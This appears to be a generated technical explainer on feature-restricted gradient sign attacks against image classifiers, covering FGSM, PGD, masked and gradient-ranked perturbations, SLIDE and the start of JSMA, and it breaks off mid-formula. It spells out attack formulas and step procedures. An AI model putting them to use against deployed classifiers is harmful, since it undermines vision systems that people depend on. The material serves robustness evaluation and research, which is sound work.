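# Feature-restricted gradient sign attacks on image classifiers and the effect of step count

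## The fast gradient sign method, its iterated form, and what counts as a feature

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine learning model misjudge it. Image classifiers assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and an alteration that fools them can be too faint for a person to notice. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest standard way to make such an image. The attacker computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would push the classifier towards a mistake, then shifts each value in that direction by the same small amount. A feature-restricted attack changes only part of the picture in this way, such as a few dozen scattered pixels or a patch in one corner.

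Attacks of this general kind predate deep learning. Early examples listed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) include two 2004 studies that fooled linear spam filters. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed the same weakness in deep image networks, using a slow numerical search for each picture. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the search with a single formula, FGSM. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied the formula repeatedly in small steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) then used the repeated version, called projected gradient descent (PGD), as its main tool for both attacking and training networks.

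### The image, the loss and the gradient

A feature is an input value that an attack may change. A colour image of h by w pixels has 3hw features, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses the common convention of scaling every value to lie between 0 and 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and so 3,072 features. An image from ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, often enters the network at 224 × 224 pixels and so has 150,528 features.

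Here x is the list and y is the true class. The classifier turns x into one score per class (the logits), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest other score, so a negative margin means a wrong answer. Training uses a smoother measure of error, the loss L(x, y). This is normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. It is close to zero when the classifier is confident and right, and grows without limit as that probability shrinks toward zero.

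Training and attack both use backpropagation, which *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) explains from the beginning. Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards through the layers to compute the rate at which the loss changes with each of the network's parameters. Training uses these rates to adjust the parameters and reduce the loss, while the images stay fixed. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and continues the backward pass to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each feature. These rates form the gradient with respect to the input, g = (g₁, …, gₙ), where n is the number of features. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

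### A single step

Suppose no feature may move by more than a perturbation limit ε. Which change δ raises the loss most? For a deep network nobody can answer that exactly at reasonable cost, so Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss with its linear approximation around x:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The first term on the right is fixed. The rest is a sum in which each δᵢ has its own limit and no limit ties one feature to another, so the attacker can maximise it term by term. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, and where gᵢ is negative it is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term comes to ε|gᵢ|. A feature with zero gradient contributes nothing, and the sign function, which returns 0 there, leaves it alone. The answer is therefore

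x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). With three features, a gradient of (0.5, −2, 0.1) and ε = 0.01, the change is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01) and the predicted rise is 0.01 × 2.6 = 0.026. The third feature moves exactly as far as the second while adding a twentieth as much to the loss, which is one reason to ask whether an attack needs all of its features.

The same sum explains how imperceptible changes can greatly alter a classifier's output. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that in a linear model with n features and weights of average magnitude m, the score shifts by εmn. This shift grows with the number of features, while the largest change to any one feature stays at ε. They argued for limiting each feature separately because digital images have limited precision. An 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should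 not give different answers for two images whose features all differ by less than that. Researchers now usually allow larger changes, most commonly up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

For logistic regression the method is exact, because the loss depends on x only through a weighted sum. A logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% wrong after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25. For a deep network, the method assumes that the loss stays roughly linear across the whole allowed range. The attack often succeeded there too. On rescaled CIFAR-10 images, with ε = 0.1, a convolutional network mislabelled 87.15% of the altered pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues took such results as evidence that adversarial examples exist because networks behave too linearly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026)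 lists this explanation beside several others, including reliance on patterns that predict the label but are easily disrupted.

A raw step can carry a feature outside the range that a real image allows. Implementations therefore clip the result, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes; the same survey describes a variant that uses the gradient itself in place of its sign. So far the attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong class will do. An attacker who wants one particular class t instead lowers the loss for t. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets the two rules side by side, and the targeted one is

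x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t))

where ∇L(x, t) is the gradient with respect to the image, computed as if t were the true label.

### Repeated steps

Once the image has moved, the gradient at the new point may differ from the old one. Kurakin and colleagues recompute it after every small step. Their basic iterative method, also called I-FGSM, starts at x₀ = x and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

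where α is the step size. Clip puts each feature back into the interval that runs from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε), with xᵢ the feature's original value. If ε = 0.03, a feature that began at 0.98 may end anywhere between 0.95 and 1. Because the interval stays centred on the original image, the total change to a feature never exceeds ε, however many steps the attack takes. On the 0–255 scale Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1 and took as many steps as the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives ten steps at ε = 8. This was a rule of thumb, meant to let features reach the edge of the allowed range at a bearable cost.

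For the targeted version, they replaced y with t and the plus sign with a minus. They chose the class to which the network gave the lowest probability as t, because ImageNet contains many similar classes and they thought it uninteresting to make a network confuse one breed of sled dog with another.

PGD has almost the same rule:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

Here Π stands for projection, which replaces any point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. When the only constraints are the limit ε and the valid pixel range, clipping each feature separately finds that nearest point, so Π and Clip do the same thing. Projection differs from clipping when the allowed set has another shape, for example when the attacker may change only a certain number of pixels. A targeted attack again subtracts the step and uses t. Mądry and colleagues use "descent" to mean descent on the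 negative of the loss, since the untargeted attack increases the loss itself.

In practice, PGD usually differs from I-FGSM in its random start. Mądry and colleagues begin each run at a random point within ε of the image. I-FGSM follows the same path whenever it is run on the same image with the same settings, whereas a new random start gives PGD a new path and another chance to find a misclassification. However, the name PGD does not guarantee a random start. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) use it for an attack that starts from the unaltered image.

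Mądry and colleagues also framed all of these methods as attempts to solve the same problem, maximising L(x + δ, y) over an allowed set of changes δ. FGSM tries to do this in a single step, while the iterated methods recompute the gradient after each step and adjust their direction. The number of steps worth using has to be determined by experiment.

### Measuring the size of a change

Three measures of the size of δ are commonly used to define an allowed set. L0 is the number of nonzero entries in δ. L2 is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. L∞ is the largest absolute value of any entry, so ε in FGSM is a limit on L∞.

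Suppose an attack on a two-pixel colour image changes the first pixel's red, green and blue values by (0.03, 0, −0.04) and leaves the second pixel alone. The L∞ norm of the change is 0.04, and its L2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. Its L0 norm is 2 when counting colour channels and 1 when counting pixels. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, treating a pixel as changed if any of its three channels differs, and *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses the same rule.

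The choice of measure matters when an attack changes only part of an image. An FGSM step of 8/255 that changes all 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 1.74. Turning one pixel from black to white has an L2 length of √3, or about 1.73. The two changes are nearly equal in L2, although the first is faint and covers the whole image while the second is a conspicuous dot. They differ widely in L∞ (8/255 versus 1) and in L0 (3,072 changed features versus 3).

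### What an attack may touch

To restrict an attack to certain features is to fix which entries of δ may differ from zero. A mask M, a list of ones and zeros in the shape of the image, does this in the formula:

x′ = x + ε · M ⊙ sign(g)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The attack does not change features outside the mask, so the attacker forgoes any increase in the loss that changing them would have caused.

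The finest restriction selects individual channels, so an attack might change a pixel's red value but not its green or blue. More often, the restriction selects whole pixels. *Location Matters* (2026), which protects photographs of faces against image generators that could be tuned to a particular person, uses one mask value for all three channels of each pixel. A mask can also select a region. *XSPA* (2026) changes only the pixels on two thin lines that cross the image diagonally. It applies the mask after every clipped sign step, so pixels outside the lines stay unchanged throughout the attack.

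In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) call channels and pixels "not directly comparable" and give figures for both. They ran a random search, which needs no gradients, against VGG, a standard ImageNet network. The network misclassified 98.2% of the test images when the search could change 50 pixels, and 92.8% when it could change 50 single channels. Fifty pixels contain 150 channel values, so the pixel search could change three times as many values under the same nominal budget.

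The limit on how far each feature moves is separate from the limit on how many features move. Kurakin and colleagues contrasted their attack with one on face recognition that used printed glasses frames. The glasses attacker could change only the pixels on the frames, but by a large amount, whereas theirs could change every pixel, but only slightly. The usual test at a fixed pixel budget has no ε. For example, the attacker in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) may change at most k pixels and give each of them any valid colour.

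In this literature, "feature-level attack" often refers to features other than input values. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) uses "feature" for an input value when it describes FGSM. In *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, Luo, Ge and Wang (2025) use it for activations in a network's middle layers. Their attack changes pixels in clipped sign steps, using a loss designed to disrupt those activations. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) use it for patterns that a person can describe, such as coloured circles, which they produce by altering the internal representations of an image generator. L0 can also have a different meaning, as in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), where it counts active internal units.

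### Whose gradients, and what a result proves

All of the formulas above need gradients. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model and computes them directly. Few real attackers know this much, but NIST gives the main reason for studying white-box attacks, which is that they test a system against the worst adversary it could face. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model beyond, perhaps, its outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between. An attacker without access to the gradients can use transfer, crafting the image on a substitute model and hoping that it fools the target too.

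FGSM can lower a network's accuracy much more when it uses that network's own gradients than when it uses another network's. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on PGD examples to make it more robust, and it labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. FGSM with the classifier's own gradients reduced its accuracy to 56.1%. Accuracy fell only to 67.0% with gradients from a separately trained copy, and to 85.6% with gradients from a copy trained only on unaltered images.

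Researchers run white-box attacks mostly to measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and would still label correctly under every allowed change. Doldo and colleagues note that checking every allowed change is in general computationally intractable. An attack can show that an image is not robust by finding a change that makes the classifier mislabel it, but if the attack finds none, a better one might still succeed. The accuracy measured under an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof, provide a lower bound.

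For an ordinary network, the upper bound can be decisive. Salvatore and colleagues used one that classified 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0% at ε = 8/255. A weak attack can make a hardened network look more robust than it is. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then built attacks that succeeded against it on every image they tried.

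Smaller gaps persist among current tests. PGD with 20 steps is still the standard measure for work such as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026). In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one hardened ImageNet model kept 48.4% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD but 42.4% under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of several attacks, with the same limit of 4/255. The six-point difference represents images that PGD had wrongly counted as robust.

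A mask changes the set of images that such a bound describes. An unmasked attack can produce every image that a masked attack can at the same ε, so a classifier's true robust accuracy is at least as high with the mask as without it.

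## Perturbing only a region fixed in advance

The simplest feature-restricted attack changes only a region that the attacker chose before computing any gradient. This region might be the center of the image, its border, everything outside the main object, or a random set of pixels. The mask M then stays constant, and the gradient determines only whether each feature inside it increases or decreases.

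### The masked update

In an iterated attack, the mask multiplies every sign step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · M ⊙ sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

PGD's random start needs the same mask, since it would otherwise add noise to the whole image before the first step. The mask saves hardly any computation, because backpropagation runs through the whole network regardless of which features the attacker perturbs.

### Masking the steps and cropping the result

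An attacker could also attack the whole image and then erase the changes outside the region. For a single FGSM step, this gives the same image as a masked step, because FGSM computes one gradient, at the original image, and sets each feature's change from that feature's own entry in the gradient.

With more than one step, cropping an unmasked attack can give a different result from masking it from the start, because each new gradient depends on how earlier steps changed the other features. Take two features whose changes a and b alter the loss by b − 0.2a + 10ab, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05. The gradient is (−0.2 + 10b, 1 + 10a). An unmasked attack first moves to (−0.05, 0.05). The increase in b makes the gradient for a positive, so a reverses direction, and after four steps the attack reaches (0.1, 0.1) and raises the loss by 0.18. Cropping this result to the first feature leaves (0.1, 0),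 which lowers the loss by 0.02. If the attack is masked to the first feature from the start, b stays at zero and the gradient for a stays at −0.2, so the attack ends at (−0.1, 0) and raises the loss by 0.02.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, use both operations for different purposes. They measure a region's importance to an attack by dividing the image into an 8 × 8 grid, forbidding changes in some of the cells, and rerunning the whole attack to see how large a change it now needs. They study how the parts of an existing perturbation work together by setting some of those parts to zero and recording how the class scores respond. Both times, they average over many combinations with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

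The repeated attacks showed that the size of a perturbation in part of an image is a poor guide to how much the attack depends on that part. I-FGSM spread its changes evenly over a photograph of a girl, although her face mattered most. Wang and colleagues compared I-FGSM with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change that causes a misclassification. The two attacks put their changes in rather different places, with an average overlap of 0.47 to 0.67 on a scale where 1 means identical. The regions they depended on overlapped more, at 0.68 to 0.76. Each average comes from ten images.

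For FGSM, cropping a finished perturbation is equivalent to masking the attack in advance, so an experiment on defences also shows how FGSM performs with a random mask. In *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied how much of a perturbation a defender must remove. They attacked a ResNet-152 network on 10,000 ImageNet images and deleted random parts of the finished FGSM perturbations. With ε at 4 or 8 on the 0–255 scale, deleting half of the perturbation made almost no difference. At ε = 8, deleting 80% raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%, against 79% on unaltered images, so the attack had perturbed far more features than it needed to. At ε = 1, deleting 80% helped more, but accuracy was still nearly 30 points below accuracy on unaltered images.

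Perturbations that only just move an image into another class behave very differently, because losing a few pixels can undo them. *Exploiting the Sensitivity of L2 Adversarial Examples to Erase-and-Restore* (2020) tested examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack on a CIFAR-10 network. The study erased a random 5–15% of the pixels and filled the gaps by inpainting, which estimates missing pixels from those around them. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to between 3.1% and 7.1%, while unaltered images treated the same way kept an accuracy of at least 90.5%.

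If a cropped perturbation still fools the network, a masked attack can succeed on that image. A failure is only weak evidence that a masked attack would also fail, because running the attack under the mask might produce a different perturbation that works.

### The first-order cost of a mask

The linear approximation behind FGSM also gives an estimate of what the attacker loses by leaving part of the image alone. Outside the mask every δᵢ is zero, so those terms drop out of the sum g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ. Inside it, each term can still reach ε|gᵢ|. The predicted rise in the loss is therefore

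gain = ε · Σ |gᵢ|, summed over the features i inside the mask

This is a special case of a rule that Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) prove for any norm in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. To first order, the most an attacker can add to the loss is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. For an L∞ limit, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. In their experiments with unmasked attacks, the first-order predictions closely matched the measured damage.

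Suppose g = (0.9, −0.5, 0.2, −0.1) and ε = 0.1. FGSM on all four features changes them by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), for a gain of 0.1 × 1.7 = 0.17. Restricting it to the last two features makes the change (0, 0, 0.1, −0.1) and the gain 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Restricting it to the first two gives a gain of 0.14. Both masks cover half of the features, but the mask on the first two keeps 82% of the full gain, while the mask on the last two keeps 18%.

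The attacker can make up for a poor mask by moving each feature further. Gaining 0.15 from the last two features alone requires ε = 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5, half the range from black to white. Many features would hit the end of the valid range before moving that far, and the linear approximation is doubtful over such a distance.

If a mask contains a share s of the total absolute gradient, a masked step needs a limit of ε/s to match the gain of an unmasked step with limit ε. When the gradient is spread evenly, s equals the share p of features that the mask covers, so an attack on a tenth of the image needs ten times the ε. An unmasked sign step over n features has L2 length ε√n, and a masked step with the same gain has L2 length (ε/s)√(pn). The masked step is therefore shorter only if s is greater than √p. For example, a square covering 16% of the image must contain more than 40% of the absolute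 gradient for the masked step to be shorter.

### Centre, frame and scattered pixels

In *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples*, Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020) measured these drawbacks on ImageNet with AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They crafted each example on one network and tested it on another, which gives six ordered pairs. Their masks were a central square, an outer frame and a random selection of pixels, each in three sizes covering about 17%, 28% and 45% of the image. The attack took up to 250 masked sign steps of 0.004 (about 1/255). It had no ε, so only the valid pixel range limited the change, and the final size of the change was one of the measured results.

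On average, 76% of the masked examples still fooled the second network. However, for each pair of networks, Ozbulak and colleagues started from 2,000 images on which the unmasked attack was already known to transfer. The unmasked attack therefore scores 100% by construction, and images on which only the masked attack would have worked were excluded. The 76% is the share of the unmasked attack's successes that survived masking, not the success rate of a masked attack on new images.

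For the smallest masks, the average size of the change for two of the six pairs was as follows.

| Mask (about 17% of pixels) | AlexNet to ResNet-50, L2 | AlexNet to ResNet-50, L∞ | ResNet-50 to VGG-16, L2 | ResNet-50 to VGG-16, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole image) | 6.39 | 0.05 | 3.76 | 0.02 |
| Central square | 5.33 | 0.11 | 2.79 | 0.06 |
| Random pixels | 7.41 | 0.13 | 3.81 | 0.08 |
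| Outer frame | 10.1 | 0.20 | 4.32 | 0.11 |

At this size, the L2 change was smallest for the centre, larger for random pixels and largest for the frame in all six pairs. Photographs tend to have their subject in the middle, so this order fits the idea that some regions hold more of the useful gradient. For every pair, the average L∞ change was higher with the centre and frame masks than without a mask, as the formula predicts.

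The smallest square lowered the average L2 for all six pairs, but the largest did so for only three. A larger square never requires a larger change for the attack to succeed, because it permits every change that a smaller one does. The likely cause is the sign step, which moves every permitted feature by the same amount, however small its gradient. A larger square therefore increases the L2 of the change for little gain in the loss.

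The same reasoning applies to the 43% of cases in which the masked example had a lower L∞ than its unmasked counterpart. An unmasked attacker could have made the same change, so these cases show that the search over the whole image was inefficient, not that the mask made the network easier to fool. The averages for masked attacks also include only the examples that still transferred, which probably favours images that were already easy to attack.

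A valid certificate at a given ε covers every change within ε, whichever pixels it falls on, and L2 certificates work the same way. Ozbulak and colleagues' suggestion that smaller changes could undermine existing defences, "certified or not", therefore cannot be right for certified defences. It makes more sense for defences tested only with attacks on the whole image.

### Shrinking the central region

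In *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) applied central masks of decreasing size to FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. They used 50 images from nine ImageNet classes and one network, Inception v3. They describe their mask parameter γ as the fraction of pixels that the attack may change.

| γ | FGSM success | PGD success | Carlini-Wagner success | Extra PGD steps | Extra Carlini-Wagner steps |
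|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 76% | 100% | 82% | – | – |
| 0.75 | 72% | 100% | 88% | 66% | 6% |
| 0.50 | 60% | 84% | 82% | 392% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 36% | 72% | 2,258% | 589% |

Reddy and Gujral conclude that iterated attacks withstand restriction better than FGSM does, but the success rates are not directly comparable because the attacks had different criteria for success. PGD and Carlini-Wagner had to change the network's prediction within 250 steps. FGSM only had to halve the network's confidence in its original prediction, so a drop from 98% to 49% counted as a success even if the prediction stayed the same. FGSM also had a larger perturbation limit, with ε = 0.05 compared to 0.02 for PGD.

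Comparing each attack with its own unmasked result avoids both problems. At the smallest mask, FGSM kept 11 of its 38 successes (29%) and PGD kept 18 of 50 (36%), a gap that could easily be chance. The Carlini-Wagner attack kept 36 of 41 (88%). It has no ε, so it could compensate for the lost area with larger changes, as the attacker did with the last two features in the example above. At γ = 0.75, its success rate rose from 82% to 88%, a difference of three images.

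The masks were also much smaller than the paper states. FGSM moves nearly every permitted feature by exactly ε, so the average change over the whole image should be proportional to the mask's area. If γ were a fraction of the pixels, masks of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 would reduce the average change by 25%, 50% and 75%. Reddy and Gujral report reductions of 43.37%, 74.47% and 93.71%. These figures fit γ as a fraction of the side length, which would give reductions of 1 − γ², or 44%, 75% and 94%. With sides rounded to whole pixels, squares of 225 and 75 pixels on their 299 × 299 images give exactly 43.37% and 93.71%. The steep losses at γ = 0.25 therefore occurred when the attacks could change only about 6% of the pixels, a quarter of the stated share.

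The figures for PGD are also doubtful. Reddy and Gujral list a step size of 0.01 and an ε of 0.02. One unmasked step produces changes from −0.01 to +0.01, and the limit keeps all changes between −0.02 and +0.02. The range could therefore roughly double at most, yet the reported increase at γ = 0.25 is 289%. The average change over the whole image fell by 70% while the perturbed area fell by 94%, so the average change inside the mask was nearly five times as large as before, which is also too much. Either PGD exceeded the stated limit or the figures measure something else.

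A smaller region gives less gain per step, so it plausibly requires more steps. At γ = 0.25, PGD needed almost 24 times as many steps as on the whole image. Since the cap was 250 steps, the unmasked attack must have succeeded in about ten on average. But if the attack had enforced ε, each feature could have reached its limit in two steps, and later steps could only have moved features back and forth within that limit. The step counts may therefore reflect an attack whose changes kept growing.

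### The object and its background

A mask can also depend on the image's content. *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019) used an object detector to draw a box around the main object, then used PGD to change only the pixels outside it. In this attack on Inception v3, the correct class dropped out of the top ten predictions for all nine images tested. The boxes were imprecise, so some parts of the objects may have lain outside them. The results show that such attacks exist, but nine images are too few to estimate a success rate.

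*LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) used a plainly visible patch of noise that covered 2% of the pixels and none of the main object, and it fooled Inception v3 with very high success. The patch covered a much smaller area than the low-visibility attack but made larger changes within it. The gain formula allows for both attacks because it multiplies the limit on each change by the gradient collected over the region.

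Restricting an attack to the background reduces its success much more when the attacker can change only a few pixels. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) compared such attacks on three ImageNet networks. Confining them to the foreground reduced their success by 5.86% on average, compared with 58.04% for the background. Successful background attacks lowered confidence in the original answer by 8.92% on average, compared with 15.21% for foreground attacks. Although these were not gradient sign attacks, the results suggest why a background mask can work for PGD, which can combine small contributions from thousands of pixels, but fail for an attack that relies on a few very sensitive ones.

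Perturbations may concentrate more on the object when a network has been adversarially trained. Wang and colleagues grouped the pixels of finished perturbations into clusters that acted together, and found that 56–69% of the clusters lay mainly in the foreground on ordinary networks, compared with 79–90% on adversarially trained ones. This suggests that restricting an attack to the background would weaken it more against an adversarially trained network, though they did not test background-only attacks on either kind.

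### Masks made from the texture of the image

Changes to a busy texture are harder to notice than changes to a clear sky. Hassan, Younis and colleagues, in *Integrating Single-Shot Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) with Classical Image Processing Techniques*, therefore built masks from the image itself. They cut each colour channel into 5 × 5 pixel patches and computed each patch's entropy, which measures how varied its pixel values are. They discarded patches with entropy below a threshold and multiplied a single FGSM perturbation by the resulting mask. Other versions used the variance of each patch or one of three frequency transforms.

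On the ImageNet validation set, plain FGSM changed Inception v3's prediction for 78.12% of images, and FGSM with the entropy mask did so for 72.78%. Both attacks changed the predictions of the other three networks for nearly all images. For AlexNet, for example, the rates were 99.74% with plain FGSM and 99.46% with the mask.

The small loss of success was measured at the lowest entropy threshold, 0.2, where the mask removed very little of the perturbation. The mean squared error between the original and altered images was 0.018, about the same as for plain FGSM. On a scale from 0 to 1, that corresponds to a typical change of 0.13 per feature, more than four times the common limit of 8/255. The mask became properly selective at a threshold of 0.7, where the error fell to 0.006. A version with a different ε for each colour channel reached a similarity to the original of 0.88, compared with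 0.62 for plain FGSM, on a standard index that equals 1 for identical images. Hassan and colleagues give no success rates at that threshold, so it remains unclear whether any single mask can both keep the attack strong and make it less visible.

Their tables also appear to contain a copying error. The success rates for the variance mask and the Fourier transform mask are identical to two decimal places on all four networks, whether ε is fixed or varies by channel. Two masks this different are unlikely to agree on all eight figures, so at least one set is probably wrong.

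### A fixed X

The X-shaped mask of *XSPA* is the same whatever the image shows. Its two diagonal lines contain 1,532 pixels of a 384 × 384 image, or 1.04%, and each feature on them may change by up to ε = 0.25, about eight times the usual 8/255. If the gradient were spread evenly, the formula would give this mask only about 8% of the first-order gain of an unmasked step at 8/255.

The attack targeted four CLIP-type models, which classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. Even though it changed only the masked region, 200 steps reduced accuracy on 300 photographs from 97% to 30% for the most vulnerable model and from 98% to 63.7% for the least vulnerable. The attack also used momentum and random resizing, so the mask and the sign steps alone do not account for the whole effect.

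Moving the X's crossing point or changing the angles of its lines had a small effect on the attack's success rate. Widening the lines or packing their pixels more closely raised the rate sharply, partly by adding more pixels. Among seven fixed shapes with 1,532 pixels each, the X had the highest untargeted success rate.

A mask fitted to each image did better than the X. With the same number of pixels, the same ε and 100 steps, the attack drove the model to a chosen wrong class on 83.4% of images using the X and 94.4% using the pixels with the largest gradients on the unaltered image. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 7.8 to 14.4 percentage points. The X kept the picture slightly closer to the original on the similarity index (0.973 against 0.961), although its average change per feature was a little larger.

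## Choosing features by the size of the gradient

The mask that beat the X contained the pixels with the largest gradients on the unaltered image. If the loss were linear and every feature could change by the same amount, no other mask of the same size would do better.

### Why the steepest features win

An attacker may change k features, each by at most ε. The first-order gain is ε times the sum of |gᵢ| over the features in the mask, so the attacker should choose the k features with the largest |gᵢ|. Any other mask leaves out one of these features and includes one with a smaller or equal |gᵢ|, so swapping the two never lowers the sum.

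In the earlier example, where g = (0.9, −0.5, 0.2, −0.1) and ε = 0.1, the top two features gain 0.14 of the full 0.17. The steepest feature alone gains 0.09, and the top three gain 0.16. Ranking helps because these gradients differ widely in size. If all four had the same absolute value, any pair would gain the same amount.

When the budget limits the number of pixels, the attacker can change all three colour channels of each chosen pixel, so the right score for a pixel is the sum of its channels' absolute gradients. A pixel with channel gradients (0.4, 0.4, 0.3) scores 1.1 and ranks above one with (0.9, 0.1, 0), which scores 1.0 even though it has the largest single gradient.

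### When a pixel may take any value

With a pixel budget and no ε, a chosen feature can move to the end of its valid range, and that distance varies. A feature with value xᵢ has room 1 − xᵢ if its gradient is positive and xᵢ if its gradient is negative. The first-order gain is |gᵢ| times the room, which can reverse the ranking:

| Feature | Value | Gradient | Room to move | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
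| 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.160 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 |

The two steepest features now gain 0.095 together, and the two flattest gain 0.25. A smaller version of the same correction applies when ε limits the change to each pixel, because a white pixel cannot get any brighter.

Under the linear estimate, an attacker who has chosen a pixel should push each channel to the end of its range indicated by the gradient's sign. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* calls the resulting corner of the pixel's range "the most reliable first-order quantity at a single pixel". Ranking pixels by the size of the gradient is less dependable, and the same paper found the top of that ranking unreliable on hardened ImageNet models.

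### Sparse steps under a limit on the total change

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, put gradient ranking inside an iterated attack. They limited the L1 norm of the perturbation, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all features. Under such a limit, the steepest possible step puts the whole change on the one feature with the largest |gᵢ|, because anything spent elsewhere earns less. PGD built on this rule changes one feature per step, which makes it very slow. Their alternative, Sparse L1 Descent (SLIDE), moves a group of features at once:

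1. Compute the gradient at the current image and find the q-th percentile of its absolute values.
2. Give every feature at or above that threshold the sign of its gradient, and every other feature a zero.
3. Divide the resulting list by its number of nonzero entries, so that the absolute values add up to one. Multiply it by the step size and add it to the perturbation.
4. If the total change now exceeds the limit, project the perturbation back to the nearest one that satisfies it.

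With the gradient from the example and a threshold that keeps the top half, step 2 gives (1, −1, 0, 0) and step 3 scales this to (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0). A step size of 0.2 then changes the image by (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0), which is the same masked sign step that gained 0.14. SLIDE also skips features at 0 or 1 whose gradient points outside that range, which handles the extreme case where a feature has no room to move.

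The projection shrinks every change by the same amount, stopping at zero, with the amount set so that the sizes of the changes sum to the limit. Take changes of 0.30, −0.15 and 0.02 with a limit of 0.35. Shrinking each by 0.05 leaves 0.25, −0.10 and 0, so the third feature returns to its original value. The projection can therefore undo an earlier choice. However, SLIDE does not cap the total number of changed features, since each step selects its own group and later steps can add new features to those already changed.

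The percentile q controls how many features each step changes. For a CIFAR-10 image, a step changes about 15 of the 3,072 features at q = 99.5% and about 614 at q = 80%. Tramèr and Boneh drew q at random from this range when they used SLIDE for training, because networks trained with a constant q did not become robust in general.

On undefended networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, SLIDE with a suitable q raised the loss far more than single-feature steps did. It also nearly matched EAD, a slower attack that solves an optimisation problem for each image. Both attacks left a CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 attacks with 66.6% accuracy. A CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ attacks had 19.4% accuracy under SLIDE and 17.6% under EAD. SLIDE did badly on a digit network trained against L∞ attacks, leaving it with 66.9% accuracy, compared with 15.0% under an attack that uses no gradients.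 Most pixels in those images are black, and the network's first layer gave them almost no gradient until they had brightened considerably, so SLIDE had little basis for ranking them.

### The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, introduced an earlier and more selective method, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). The attack is targeted and uses the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each class's output changes with each feature, instead of the gradient of one loss.

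For each feature i, let aᵢ be the rate for the target class and bᵢ the sum of the rates for all other classes. An attacker who plans to increase features wants aᵢ to be positive and bᵢ to be negative. The saliency score is

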